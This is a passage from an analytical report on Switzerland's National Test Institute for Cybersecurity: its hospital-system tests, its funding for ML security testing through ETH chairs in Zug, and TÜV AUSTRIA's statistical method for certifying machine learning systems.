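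Makers were less cooperative when the NTC examined the information systems used in Swiss hospitals. These systems hold diagnoses, treatment plans and laboratory results, and organise much of the daily work. *Cybersicherheit von Klinikinformationssystemen* (Castagna, Leisibach et al., 2025), the NTC's public report, describes about a year of tests on three of them, KISIM, inesKIS and Epic. Nearly all the larger Swiss hospitals use one of three to five products, yet they seldom have them tested. The report attributes this to pressure to save money, low awareness of security and unclear responsibilities.

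The NTC started the project and paid for most of it, while the hospitals helped organise it and covered some of the costs. The testers worked under real conditions in several hospitals. They informed the makers, who neither took part in the tests nor paid for them.

The testers found more than 40 vulnerabilities of medium or high severity, three of them at the highest level. Every system had serious flaws. Many were so obvious that the testers could take complete control of a system, with all its patient data, within hours. Some products did not properly encrypt the traffic between systems, and some hospitals had not separated their test systems from the ones in daily use. The most vulnerable products had an outdated design that puts much of the program's logic on the user's computer, where an attacker can alter it. The testers also found critical flaws in neighbouring systems they had not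 set out to examine.

Some makers asked the NTC and the hospitals to sign secrecy agreements, which would have prevented them from warning other hospitals or publishing the report. The NTC refuses such agreements when they protect only the maker, and the hospitals supported it. Castagna and colleagues know of hospitals that had signed similar agreements earlier. Those hospitals could not report the flaws they found to the authorities or even to another hospital under the same ownership.

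One maker officially notified its customers almost a year after the NTC first reported to it, and only after repeated pressure from the NTC and the hospitals. BACS meanwhile sent hospitals technical details over a confidential channel. By January 2025, the makers had fixed most of the relevant flaws or reduced the danger from them. Others require a new software architecture, which the makers expect to take several years.

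Any competent tester could probably have found many of these flaws. The NTC contributed by testing products that their users had neglected and by refusing the conditions that had kept earlier findings secret. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examined several German hospital systems with the German BSI, and Castagna and colleagues reported that its results, then still unpublished, were much the same as the NTC's. The German BSI's *SiKIS Final Report* (2025) followed in February.

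### The case against certificates

In 2025 the Regierungsrat said that the NTC issues no labels or certificates because they are informative only for a limited time and create the wrong incentives. In 2021 it had given a different reason, that private firms already offered certification.

An update or a new method of attack can make either a test report or a certificate obsolete, so the point about time, though true, does not favour test reports. BACS's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) says that advanced AI models help researchers find vulnerabilities quickly, and warns that attackers can use them to develop malware more efficiently.

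The NTC ties each report to a defined test period, so readers can see how old the findings are. A printed sticker can't show whether its information is out of date, but it can link to a page that is kept current. The German BSI's voluntary IT Security Label for consumer products does this with a link and a QR code. According to the BSI's *Questions and answers for costumers for the IT Security Label*, the product's page shows whether the office knows of any vulnerabilities and whether updates are available. However, the label does not give buyers an independent test, because it rests on the maker's own declaration that the product meets a standard, according to the BSI's *Questions and answers for manufacturers for the IT Security Label*.

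The objection about incentives is stronger. Makers do not fund the NTC, so its certificates would be free of the usual pressure towards leniency. But a maker who needed one to win contracts would still have little reason to go beyond the written criteria. ZVEI's *Benefits and limitations of certifications and labels* (2017), a statement from the German electrical industry association, warned that cybersecurity labels might weaken consumer protection. The association was not neutral, since its members would have had to earn those labels, but it also accepted that customers need comparable information about the security of products.

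The NTC's tests do little to help buyers compare products. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three door cameras. The NTC may have tested one of them two years ago and never looked at the others, and the hospital cannot conclude anything about those two from the lack of a test. If there were a certificate based on common requirements, the hospital could require it in the tender and reject cameras without it.

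Castagna and colleagues advise hospitals to set binding security requirements when they buy products and to check that suppliers meet them. They point to existing checklists and recommend bringing in specialists for complex purchases. This is good advice for a large hospital, but they also find in the same report that many hospitals, especially smaller ones, lack the necessary resources and have not settled who is responsible for security. Those hospitals would benefit most from an outside body's pass-or-fail decision on a product.

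Castagna and colleagues write that some of the three hospital systems were much worse than others, and that some makers had started redesigning their software early, but they name neither the systems nor the makers. There are good reasons to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw. Without names, however, a maker who did better gets no public credit, and the used-car problem that Anderson and Moore describe remains. The pilot reports on TYPO3 and QGIS are more useful in this respect because they connect findings to named components.

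A certificate can also require the maker to keep dealing with vulnerabilities, as certificates under the EUCC do. The NTC could not impose such a requirement on the maker that waited almost a year to inform its customers.

The NTC is probably right not to issue certificates. It picks products to test because they look neglected or dangerous, and certifying those few would give them an advantage over the many it doesn't test. But its refusal does buyers little harm only because other bodies issue certificates, so it isn't evidence that buyers could manage without them.

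### How much of the work concerns machine learning

Very little of the NTC's published work concerns ML products. In July 2025, the Regierungsrat listed five published analyses, which covered the TikTok app (2023), public charging stations for electric cars (2023), the Temu shopping app (2024), hospital information systems (2025) and connected devices under new European rules for radio equipment (2025). The pilot added TYPO3 and QGIS. None of these analyses tested a learned model.

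TikTok and Temu are borderline cases because both use learned models to choose what people see, which makes their services ML products in a broad sense. But the NTC analysed the mobile apps, and such models run largely on the companies' servers. The institute's hardware laboratory has also examined surveillance cameras, along with routers, alarm systems, smart plugs and children's smartwatches. The Regierungsrat describes this as work on the security risks of connected devices and does not mention image recognition.

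The NTC has studied the Swiss electricity system as an example of the opportunities and risks of AI, and reported that the system depends on proprietary foreign software and products. This sector-level study could help a grid operator see where it relies on a foreign supplier, but not whether an attacker could mislead the particular model that forecasts the next day's demand.

The canton's government writes that learned models increasingly underpin security-critical products, from the chips in bank cards to intelligent cameras, and that their security has received too little attention. One aim of its planned research partnership with the technical university ETH Zurich is to let the NTC extend its testing to ML products and their hardware.

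The institute's existing skills are still relevant to such products. If a hospital connected a diagnostic model to one of the information systems that the NTC broke into within hours, an attacker could change the patient's data before the model processed them, or change the diagnosis afterwards, without having to fool the model. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, took a similar view of the field as a whole. It concluded that AI speeds up existing trends in cybersecurity without changing the fundamentals, according to BACS's *Report on the influence of artificial intelligence in cybersecurity* (2025). That is a good reason to repair ordinary flaws first, but not to stop there, because a door camera with perfect encryption may still let in an intruder wearing printed glasses.

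The armed forces have testers who work on AI directly, at the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the federal defence procurement office. They examine whether AI systems are secure, robust and trustworthy, and assess the risks of using them in critical applications. They run experiments in the Campus's laboratories and use hackathons. The Campus lists AI among the systems in which its testers regularly find vulnerabilities, along with vehicles, satellite communications and the systems commanders use to direct troops. It does not name any AI product it has tested or describe a finding. An army may have good reasons for this discretion, and the work may well protect its own purchases, but a hospital cannot use findings it never sees. The NTC works with the Campus, so some of the expertise may reach civilian products.

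### Testing in a country that buys abroad

Supporters of the NTC argue that independent testing strengthens Switzerland's digital sovereignty. The country buys many critical products abroad and has little influence over their makers. If it also left the testing to foreign bodies, it would depend on them to choose the right products and to share what they found. The concept paper therefore recommended that Switzerland build its own testing capacity, and the Regierungsrat still describes the NTC's purpose in terms of security and digital sovereignty.

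The hospital tests support this argument. Cistec, the Zurich company that makes KISIM, sells only to Swiss hospitals. The maker of inesKIS is German, but its roughly 30 customers are all in Swiss health care. A foreign institute has little reason to examine either product, so if nobody in Switzerland does it, probably nobody will. The best argument for a national institute may therefore be the need to test products made specifically for the national market. The Swiss system also had serious flaws, so buying from a domestic company does not guarantee security.

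Epic, an American system, is closer to the case the supporters have in mind. More than 2,000 hospitals worldwide use it, but at the time of the report only two Swiss hospital groups did, so an unhappy Swiss customer matters much less to Epic than to Cistec. Testing can still improve the customers' position if they act together. Castagna and colleagues report that several hospitals in the project jointly persuaded makers to give security functions a higher priority. This is better described as bargaining power than as independence. The Swiss market has only three to five suitable products, some of which still need years of work, so a hospital that dislikes the findings has few alternatives.

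The concept paper justified a Swiss institute partly by the danger of hidden manipulation in foreign devices, but it also explained that such devices may behave perfectly during a test. This weakens the argument, because testers who see a product only from outside are much more likely to find carelessness than sabotage. The problems that the NTC reported in the hospital systems, such as missing encryption and poor architecture, look like carelessness. Finding them was well worth the effort, but it does not show whether the institute could detect sabotage by a competent intelligence service.

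How thoroughly the NTC can test an ML product without the maker's help will depend largely on where the model runs. It could test the hospital systems this way because the hospitals gave it access. A hospital can also give testers access to a face-recognition camera that runs its model on the device, although they may have to extract the model first. If the camera sends each face to a model on a server abroad, the hospital can offer the testers little more than its own account, through which they can submit pictures and see whether the door opens.

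## What it costs to staff machine learning security testing in Zug

Access to a product is of little use to an institute without staff who can attack a machine learning model. The canton of Zug plans to fund such staff at the NTC, and its budgets show what a tester costs and how much of the money would go to testing.

### The start-up money

In March 2022, Zug's parliament agreed to contribute up to 7.55 million Swiss francs (CHF) towards setting up the NTC. The canton had to pay the money in stages by 2024. The planners assumed that the institute would be complete by then, and that commissioned tests and federal contributions would cover its costs from 2025.

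By August 2024 the canton had paid the NTC about CHF 5.35 million, and the institute was behind schedule. The NTC had enough money for that year but would need the remaining CHF 2.2 million in 2025, when the 2022 decision no longer allowed the canton to pay. The cantonal government warned that without this money the NTC would face insurmountable financial difficulties in 2025 and 2026 and would probably have to close. The canton therefore paid the full remainder in 2024.

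The government initially kept the document setting out its reasoning confidential, but later attached it to Kanton Zug's *Abklärungsaufträge der ersten Sitzung der ad-hoc-Kommission betreffend Cybersicherheit* (2025), a set of written answers to a parliamentary committee. One committee member had called the early payment a gift and saw no legal basis for it. The government replied that parliament had set a deadline for paying the money but not for spending it, and that formally changing the date would have been disproportionate.

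The hope that the NTC could fund itself through commissions was optimistic, because few organisations can do so without looking for customers. While parliamentary committees were discussing the start-up money, the NTC wrote the rule against competing with private firms into its statutes, which the canton interprets as ruling out actively seeking projects. In February 2025 the members changed the statutes again, partly because the old text described the NTC as working only on commission. They feared that donors and foundations would conclude that it did not need charitable money.

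The federal contributions are harder to trace. In 2024 the cantonal government expected further federal money by 2026, and in July 2025 it wrote that the NTC's funding was secure until 2027, "with a prospect" of federal funds. Neither document gives an amount that the federal government has paid. The committee's report of December 2025 says that the NTC had raised nearly CHF 2 million from third parties, but does not name them. Some of this may be fees for tests that federal offices such as BACS have commissioned. Such fees pay for particular jobs, whereas the 2022 plan relied on regular support. On the published figures, the canton of Zug has paid most of the national institute's costs.

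### Two chairs at ETH Zurich

In January 2024, ETH Zurich proposed to strengthen the NTC through a research partnership. The cantonal government turned this into a plan for two professorships.

The chair in "AI for Cybersecurity", in the computer science department, will develop AI tools that search software for vulnerabilities on their own. Netzwoche's *Kanton Zug finanziert zwei ETH-Professuren für KI und Cybersicherheit* (2026) reports the canton's reasoning that finding such flaws without AI takes a lot of time, while a criminal may need only one. The chair in "Secure Machine Learning Systems", in the department of information technology and electrical engineering, will develop new methods for testing ML systems and study how to protect them, from the algorithms down to the chip design.

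Both chairs could do useful work on the hospital's door camera. Tools from the computer science chair might find a flaw in the camera's login or update mechanism. The electrical engineering researchers would ask whether an attacker could mislead the face recognition or get at the model through the chip it runs on. Only the electrical engineering work deals with problems specific to ML products, so about half of the money for the chairs goes directly to those problems.

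One goal in ETH Zurich's concept for the secure ML chair is to "guarantee secure access to critical technologies" that use ML. No professor can guarantee that, because testing cannot make a foreign manufacturer sell its products. The concept also mentions advising public bodies and local industry, which is more realistic.

The canton cannot order the professors to produce test methods either. The canton and the NTC may suggest research topics, and ETH will consult them when it chooses the professors, but the professors remain responsible for their research. ETH will house the two chairs in Zurich, although the 2025 proposal described them as "at the NTC". The researchers will do part of their work in Zug, where they and the NTC are to try new methods on real products.

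### The yearly CHF 3.2 million

The canton would pay up to CHF 3.2 million a year for at most 25 years, or up to CHF 80 million in all. ETH would receive up to CHF 2.2 million a year and the NTC up to CHF 1 million. In addition to its existing staff, the NTC would hire two full-time testers in 2027 and have 3.5 posts from 2028. The table shows the budget for a full year from 2028.

| Item | CHF per year | Share |
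|---|---|---|
| Two ETH chairs, with their researchers and equipment | 2,200,000 | 68.8% |
| 3.5 testers at the NTC | 560,000 | 17.5% |
| Outside experts for project management and advice | 110,000 | 3.4% |
| Test laboratory, servers and other hardware | 110,000 | 3.4% |
| Computing power, software and licences | 80,000 | 2.5% |
| Conferences, publications and advisory council | 100,000 | 3.1% |
| Administration | 40,000 | 1.3% |
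| **Total** | **3,200,000** | **100%** |

A tester costs CHF 160,000 a year in salary and social contributions. The 2027 budget allows CHF 180,000 each, and the canton does not explain the difference. Testers also need equipment and computing power. With the laboratory and the two IT lines included, the cost is about CHF 214,000 per tester. Dividing the NTC's whole CHF 1 million among the 3.5 testers gives about CHF 286,000 each.

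The share spent on testing depends on the same choice. Testers' salaries account for 17.5% of the CHF 3.2 million, and salaries, laboratory and computing together account for about 23%. The rest may still benefit testing, since the researchers may develop methods that the testers could not have developed themselves. Of the CHF 80 million that Zug is spending on cybersecurity research and testing, about CHF 14 million would pay testers.

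Most of the new staff would be researchers. A letter from the ETH Zurich Foundation, attached to the canton's answers, breaks down the CHF 1.1 million for each chair. On average, it allows CHF 263,000 for the professor, 300,000 for two or three postdoctoral researchers, 225,000 for two or three doctoral students, 100,000 for a technician, 50,000 for a part-time assistant and 70,000 for running costs, plus up to 100,000 for coordination. Not counting the part-time assistants, the two chairs would employ 12 to 16 people, about four for every new tester at the NTC.

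ETH also bears costs that the canton does not pay, such as offices, central computing and personnel administration. The Regierungsrat put these at about CHF 660,000 a year but did not make clear whether this was for one chair or both. According to the foundation's letter, indirect costs average about 60% of direct costs, which are CHF 1.1 million per chair. The CHF 660,000 is therefore for one chair, and the total for both is about CHF 1.32 million a year.

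The full yearly cost is thus closer to CHF 4.5 million, and the testers' salaries make up about 12% of it. ETH, a federal university, pays its share from its basic funding. That share may be the largest federal contribution to the plan, although none of it goes to the NTC.

### What 3.5 testers can do

If each tester works 200 days a year, the NTC gains 700 working days. France's CSPN allows 35 days for a product with important cryptography. At that rate, the new team could test twenty products a year, at CHF 50,000 each if the tests have to cover the NTC's full CHF 1 million. Twenty is an upper limit because it leaves no time for learning new methods, working with ETH or pressing manufacturers to fix flaws. The NTC's tests of three hospital information systems took about a year. Methods for testing ML products are still being developed, so a handful of thorough tests a year seems more likely.

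Testing a handful of products could still be worthwhile if the NTC chooses ones that many hospitals use, but the team would be too small to test every retrained version.

The CHF 80,000 for computing power, software and licences also limits what the team can examine. It should be enough to test a model that runs on a camera, but it would cover little testing of the largest language models, which the UK AISI examines with a budget many times larger. The committee expects the partnership to give Zug access to ETH resources such as the Alps supercomputer, which could make up for some of the difference.

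The plan also makes no allowance for rising wages, since the CHF 80 million is exactly 25 times CHF 3.2 million. If salaries rise by 1% a year, CHF 560,000 will pay for only about 2.7 testers after 25 years. The NTC would then have to find money elsewhere or cut a post.

### Who runs the NTC

Committee members were concerned about how few people control the institute. At the end of 2025 the association had five members with one vote each. One was the canton, represented by its finance director, Heinz Tännler. The others were Franz Grüter, Raphael Reischuk, Andreas Kaelin and Heinz Buhofer, all private individuals. The board decides on new members and may reject applicants without giving reasons. The canton defended this power, saying that it protects the NTC's independence and that the board had never rejected anyone.

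The NTC also contracts out its management. A company called ICPRO runs its office, which handles leadership, finance, personnel, communications and public affairs. Reischuk, a co-founder, leads the projects under a contract billed through Zühlke, where he is a partner and heads cybersecurity. One committee member objected that the association's members and its board were the same people, and that some board members had received contracts for operational work.

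The canton replied that several part-time specialists cover the office's tasks, which leaves the testers free to test. For transparency, its finance department receives copies of all suppliers' invoices, and the contractors' invoices list their time in quarter-hours.

Buying in part-time specialists is reasonable for a small institute. The invoices are a weaker justification, because they show how many hours a contractor billed but not whether someone else would have done the work better or for less. Tännler signed the management contracts as the association's president, together with Grüter, the vice-president. As finance director, he also heads the department that receives the invoices and pays the canton's contributions. None of this shows that anyone misused money. But the NTC asks makers and hospitals to trust its independence, and it would deserve that trust more if people without contracts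 or a role in its funding held most of the votes.

The NTC is subject to some outside checks. The canton's audit office reviews its accounts, although Tännler told the committee that this review is less demanding than a full audit. BACS attends board meetings in an advisory role. Its director, Florian Schütz, was a founding member of the NTC and gave up his board seat because of his appointment to BACS.

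### Objections to the plan

A committee member asked why the canton did not let the NTC concentrate on its core work and give the NTC's million directly to ETH, to a new body or to the cybersecurity centre that Zug is building for small businesses and residents. The government answered that the professors need the NTC's hardware laboratory and its contact with practitioners, and that the new centre has neither the mandate nor the specialists to apply complex research. ETH's president, Joël Mesot, supported the government's position in a letter.

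Mesot is not neutral, since ETH receives more than two thirds of the money, but the government's answer is convincing on this point. The canton has its own contract with ETH, so the chairs' funding does not pass through the NTC. If the other million also went to ETH, Zug would have more research but nobody whose main job was to try the results on products. The arrangement depends on the NTC spending its share on testers, so the budget lines for outside experts and conferences are worth watching.

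Members of the right-wing SVP did not want other cantons to benefit from Zug's millions almost free of charge, and asked about shared funding, rights of use and an agreement between cantons. The government pointed out that partners in the NTC's joint projects share the costs, and that other cantons could later buy into the cybersecurity centre. But the government had no real answer for tests that the NTC starts on its own, and there probably isn't one, because when a maker repairs a flaw, every customer benefits, including those in cantons that paid nothing. This is more an argument for federal funding than against the tests.

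Another member asked Schütz why Zug was taking on federal tasks. He answered that the federal government could not protect every small company and individual. That is a better reason for the cybersecurity centre than for a canton to finance a national test institute.

Committee members also asked what would happen if the source of the money disappeared. Zug intends to use its additional revenue from the OECD minimum tax, an international floor for the taxation of large companies. The government replied that the contributions do not depend directly on the tax and that the ordinary budget would cover any shortfall, although parliament could also cut or cancel individual measures. Zug expects about CHF 200 million a year from the tax after deductions, according to immo-invest.ch's *Zug promotes sustainability and innovation* (2026), and CHF 3.2 million is less than 2% of that. The funding is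 probably more at risk from a future parliament losing interest in the NTC than from a fall in revenue.

A committee member considered it problematic that the NTC had scanned companies' systems for weaknesses without being asked. Kaelin, the managing director, assured the committee that the NTC no longer scans systems without an explicit order. This assurance concerns other people's systems. If it also covered tests of products that the NTC had bought or that a hospital had made available, it would rule out much of the institute's most useful work.

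### Reviews after 10, 15 and 20 years

Outside experts, appointed in consultation with the canton, would review the partnership after 10, 15 and 20 years. Each time they would have to recommend continuing it unchanged, adapting it or ending it early. The government had proposed a single review of the whole partnership, but committee members feared that one partner's success might hide the other's failure. The committee therefore required the experts to also assess ETH and the NTC separately, and to pay particular attention to the benefit for Zug.

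The committee also required both partners to report each year on what they achieved as well as how they spent the money, and it added a service agreement between the canton and the NTC. It approved the amended plan by 14 votes to 0.

The first review comes late, after ten years. By then, in about 2037, Zug could have spent some CHF 32 million, and testers will probably face ML products very different from today's. The annual reports could reveal problems earlier if the service agreement sets measurable goals, such as the number of ML products tested, the number of serious flaws found and the share of those flaws that makers fixed. The number of publications or conferences would be a poor measure of testing.

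Tännler justified the 25 years on the grounds that a professorship is in effect a job for life. ETH must employ the professors until they retire, even if Zug stops paying, and has accepted that risk. The NTC's testers have no such protection, so if the canton ended the partnership after the first review, the NTC would have to find another way to pay them.

### The vote and the agreement

The government had planned the first reading in parliament for February 2026, but it took place on July 1, according to Kanton Zug's *Kurzprotokoll über die Verhandlungen des Kantonsrats* (2026). The resulting text kept the CHF 80 million limit, the yearly maximums for ETH and the NTC, and the committee's stricter reviews. It could take effect only after voters approved it or the deadline for demanding a referendum passed without a request for one.

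Kanton Zug's *Definitive Traktandenliste* (2026) lists parliament's second reading for August 27, and the canton's *alt-Cybersicherheit, 3957+3956* (2026) lists the committee's work as closed the same day. The canton and ETH signed their agreement on November 11, according to Inside IT's *Zug investiert 55 Millionen in ETH-Professuren für Cybersicherheit* (2026).

These dates suggest that parliament approved the plan and that nobody forced a referendum, though neither Inside IT nor Netzwoche mentions the vote or a referendum. For two other measures passed on July 1, the referendum period ended on September 7. A period of the same length after August 27 would have ended in early November, about a week before the signing.

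The agreement provides up to CHF 55 million over 25 years, which equals the chairs' CHF 2.2 million a year. It does not include the NTC's share of up to CHF 25 million, from which the testers' salaries would come. That share requires a separate service agreement between the canton and the NTC, and neither outlet reports that they have signed one.

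## How TÜV AUSTRIA certifies a machine learning system

The testers whom Zug hopes to fund will need a method for examining learned models. TÜV AUSTRIA, a private inspection company that began with steam technology in the nineteenth century, now also certifies machine learning systems. It has described its method in detail but has not published its full catalogue of requirements. The method centres on a statistical test with a pass mark.

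*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) explains how TÜV AUSTRIA certifies a machine learning system. Everyone who wrote it works for TÜV AUSTRIA or its partners, so it is the certifier's own account. It is a good source for what the auditors check and why. It mentions several audits of systems in use, but not how many there were or how many applicants failed, so readers cannot judge how strict the auditors are.

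### The certifier and its partners

TÜV AUSTRIA began developing its certification for machine learning systems in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz, headed by Sepp Hochreiter. Winter, Eder and colleagues presented the first version in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, an applied research centre in Upper Austria, joined in 2022. In 2023, the centre and TÜV AUSTRIA founded a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, to bring the audits to market.

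The certifier contributes auditors and customers, and the two research partners contribute the science. According to Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023), the state government's press document on the founding, the joint venture has access to more than 80 experts in data science and in developing, testing and auditing models. Most of them probably have other jobs as well, but the pool is still much larger than the 3.5 testers in Zug's budget.

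*Zertifizierung von Machine Learning Systemen*, Johannes Kepler University Linz's record of a research project that ran from March 2022 to February 2025, gives the project's aim as extending the catalogue to safety-critical applications. The university lists the project as funded research and names TÜV AUSTRIA and the Hagenberg centre in its title, apparently as sponsors. The certifier therefore seems to have paid for at least part of the research behind its own product, whereas in Zug the canton pays for research that any tester may use. The arrangement in Linz gives the researchers real cases to work on and the certifier a method it could hardly have developed alone, but it also means that some of the people best able to criticise the method have a stake in its success.

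The system's maker is the certifier's customer. TRUSTIFAI also offers training and "pre-audits" to find departures from the catalogue before the real audit. A pre-audit can save a maker from an expensive failure, but a company that sells both the preparation and the certificate has some reason to want the system to pass. In the Common Criteria, a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. No outside body does this here, because Schweighofer and colleagues state that the approach is not part of an accredited scheme or of the official assessments under the EU's AI Act. They use "certification" to mean a statement that a system meets the catalogue's requirements.

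*Solution*, TÜV AUSTRIA's page on the service, lists six steps. The auditors go through the requirements with the maker, then study its documents and interview its staff. Next they inspect the model and related material, including the model's protection against manipulation. If the system passes, they issue a certificate, return for a monitoring audit every year and require recertification after three years.

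The service covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples that come with the right answers. The door camera would qualify, since its developers can label each pair of photographs as the same person or different people. The method also requires a specific intended use, which excludes general-purpose language models. Schweighofer and colleagues leave assessing models without a specific intended use to future work.

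### What the auditors want to see

The catalogue has three pillars: Secure Software Development, Functional Requirements, and Ethics & Data Privacy.

Under the software pillar, auditors check whether developers receive regular security training, install patches and deploy new versions safely. The maker must also work out what an attacker might want from the system and plan how to protect it. For the door camera, that would include the staff photographs, the model and control of the lock. This pillar is only a baseline, and Schweighofer and colleagues say that AI systems with relevant risks need a separate certificate under a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 or IEC 62443, which deals with industrial systems. The hospital would therefore still need somebody to examine the camera's login and network connections.

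The functional requirements are the core of the catalogue. Their 13 sections cover a system from the first idea to daily operation. The table gives five examples, with mistakes that the auditors have found.

| Section | What the maker must provide | A mistake from past audits |
|---|---|---|
| Application domain | A definition of where and on which inputs the system will work | Developers trained and tested on data from German-speaking countries, for use across Europe |
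| Data collection | Records of all sources and of how people labelled the data | Developers imitated difficult conditions with image filters instead of photographing them |
| Pre-processing | A reproducible record of every change to the data | Images from one video ended up in both the training and the test data |
| Quantitative inspection | A valid statistical test on data kept back from training | The test data did not resemble real use |
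| Failure handling | A fallback for unexpected inputs | Nobody logged when the fallback took over |

Auditors have also found problems that have little to do with mathematics. Some systems had an unclear business case, and others were built for tasks that a few simple rules could have handled. Some makers had never considered that a user might try to fool the system.

Under the ethics and privacy pillar, auditors first ask whether the system should be built at all. They then look at accessibility, discrimination and data protection. They often have to ask where the maker processes personal data and how far the system can identify and track people. A face-recognition camera does this by design, so its maker would have to assess the effect on staff rights and document the protective measures.

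### Defining the application domain

Schweighofer and colleagues call their central idea "functional trustworthiness". Under this approach, the maker defines the system's application domain statistically, sets a minimum performance based on the risk, and tests the system on independent samples to show that it meets that minimum.

The maker defines the domain in three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a procedure for drawing samples. For the door camera, the intended use might be indoor corridors in hospitals, by day and night. The inputs might have to show one uncovered face within two metres, at a stated resolution and brightness. Under the sampling procedure, testers might pick random times over a month in ten hospitals and record the next person without access rights, so another laboratory could repeat the test.

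The sampling procedure can change what a result means. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If testers draw parts at random, the system can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy means the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Similarly, testing a camera mainly on daytime visitors could miss poor performance at night.

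People may read the written definition differently, for example on whether cleaners with hair nets are part of the camera's domain. The paper borrows a standard from product liability law, which is how an average informed user would understand the description. This is sensible, but it leaves the question of whether the test data are "representative" partly a matter of judgement.

### Setting the minimum

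The maker derives the minimum performance from the business case, its legal duties and a risk analysis. The camera needs at least two limits, one on how often it lets strangers in and one on how often it locks staff out. If 20 strangers a day tried the drug store's door, a camera that admitted 1% of them would let in one stranger every five days on average. At 0.1%, it would let in one every 50 days. A hospital might accept the lower rate for a storeroom with a guard nearby, but reject both rates for the room where it keeps opioids.

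Statistics cannot determine which limit is right. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the strictness of the test should depend on how much of the remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. That is a weak point, because the hospital rather than the developers loses the drugs if the camera fails. A buyer should therefore read the limits and the domain definition before giving the certificate any weight.

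### Keeping the test data independent

Developers must not train the model on the test data, and they should not be able to inspect the data either. Otherwise the model may reproduce answers memorized during training, a problem known as data leakage.

In a well-known case, developers trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and split the images at random into training and validation data. Images of the same patient ended up in both sets, and the model used features of individual patients to predict the answer. When the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the measured performance fell.

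For the camera, independence means that ten photographs of one stranger do not count as ten strangers. The maker also cannot train the system on a public collection of faces and then test it on the same people.

### How many strangers the test needs

Suppose the camera admits a share p of all strangers in its domain. It then turns away n independently chosen strangers in a row with probability (1−p)^n. If p were 1%, it would turn away all of 299 strangers with a probability of just under 5%. So if the camera admits none of 299 strangers, testers can exclude a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, n must satisfy (1−p)^n ≤ 0.05, so to exclude a rate of 0.1% or more, testers need 2,995 strangers, about ten times as many.

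The 95% means that a camera at or above the limit would pass such a test at most once in twenty attempts. It does not mean that this particular camera has a 95% chance of being good enough.

If the camera admits somebody, the result is weaker. For k admissions, testers must add the probabilities of 0 through k admissions, and the sum must not exceed 0.05. The table shows the results.

| Strangers admitted | Rate that 299 strangers can exclude | Strangers needed to exclude 1% |
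|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The testers must choose the sample size and the permitted number of admissions in advance. Suppose they plan to test 299 strangers, but the camera admits one, so they extend the test to 473 in the hope that it admits no more. With this second chance, a camera that admits 1% of strangers has about a 7.6% probability of passing, instead of 5%. If the maker may keep extending the test, a bad camera is even more likely to pass.

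A small test can also fail a good product. Suppose the limit is 1% and a camera admits only 0.1% of strangers. It would still fail the test with 299 strangers about a quarter of the time, because one admission is enough to fail. If testers use 473 strangers and permit one admission, the same camera passes about 92% of the time. A careful maker may therefore prefer the larger test even though it costs more.

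Schweighofer and colleagues give an example in which a system must be right more than 90% of the time and is right 94% of the time in the test. With 100 test samples, a system that was right only 90% of the time would have an 11.7% probability of doing at least this well, so the evidence is too weak. With 200 samples and the same test accuracy, the probability drops to 3.2%, and the system passes. Buyers therefore can't conclude much from a brochure's claim of 94% accuracy unless the maker also gives the number of samples.

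Collecting the samples is harder than doing the arithmetic. Recording nearly 3,000 different people in real hospital corridors would take a long time, and each of them may have a say over the use of their face. A maker will be tempted to use ready-made portraits instead, but the test would then cover a different domain.

### When the maker retrains the model

A retrained model needs a new test, but each test has a 5% risk of passing a bad model, so the risk of passing at least one bad model grows with each new version. If the maker releases a new version every month and each one admits exactly 1% of strangers, the probability that at least one version passes is about 46% after twelve independent tests.

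Schweighofer and colleagues propose two remedies from medical and industrial statistics. In fixed sequence testing, testers examine the versions in order and give each the full 5% error allowance, but once a version fails, no later one can pass, which is harsh on a maker who had one bad month. The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the planned versions. When a version passes, testers add its share to the next version's, but the share of a version that fails is lost. With twelve equal shares, the first version would have to turn away 546 strangers without a mistake, instead of 299.

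Both procedures control the risk of ever approving a bad version, but they burden makers who update often. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this part of their work as ongoing research. For now, they hold that a maker generally loses its certificate if it changes the model without approval, although a careful refinement should be possible if the new version goes through the same assessments. That is stricter than current practice for much commercial software, but it gives makers of learned models a rule where the Common Criteria leave the question open.

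### Why the guarantee can lapse

The calculation assumes that future strangers come from the same population as the strangers in the test. Suppose the camera admits 1% of unmasked strangers, and nobody wore a mask during the test. During a later influenza wave, one stranger in ten wears a surgical mask. If the camera accepts everyone in a mask, it now admits 10.9% of strangers, even though neither the model nor the certificate has changed.

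A theorem in the paper shows that the error rate can rise by no more than the "total variation distance" between the old and new populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. In the example, the distance is 0.1, so the rate could rise by at most ten percentage points. Hospitals seldom learn the true error rate in daily use, because a stranger who got in will not report it. The operator can instead monitor the images for signs of change and, if they appear, check the camera on a fresh set of labelled examples. Some changes are harmless, and a new wall colour, for example, may make no difference.

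Measuring such distances is hard for images, which consist of many thousands of numbers. The auditors use a neural network to reduce each image to a few features and then compare those. A yearly audit would probably miss a winter when people wear masks, so detecting such changes depends largely on the operator's own monitoring. Land Oberösterreich mentions continuous monitoring for high-risk applications.

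An attacker breaks the assumption altogether, because the test measures how often random strangers get in, and a thief chooses his appearance deliberately. If glasses with a certain printed pattern open the door every time, and none of the 2,995 strangers wore them, the camera passes with a perfect score and a thief wearing them still gets in. A larger random sample hardly helps, because practically nobody wears such glasses by chance.

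TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors add a separate check for input manipulation. The maker must identify ways to manipulate the input and define how to measure the size of a manipulation. It must then consider possible defences and, finally, test the model with current attack methods suited to it. If the maker has installed a defence, it must also measure how much protection the defence adds.

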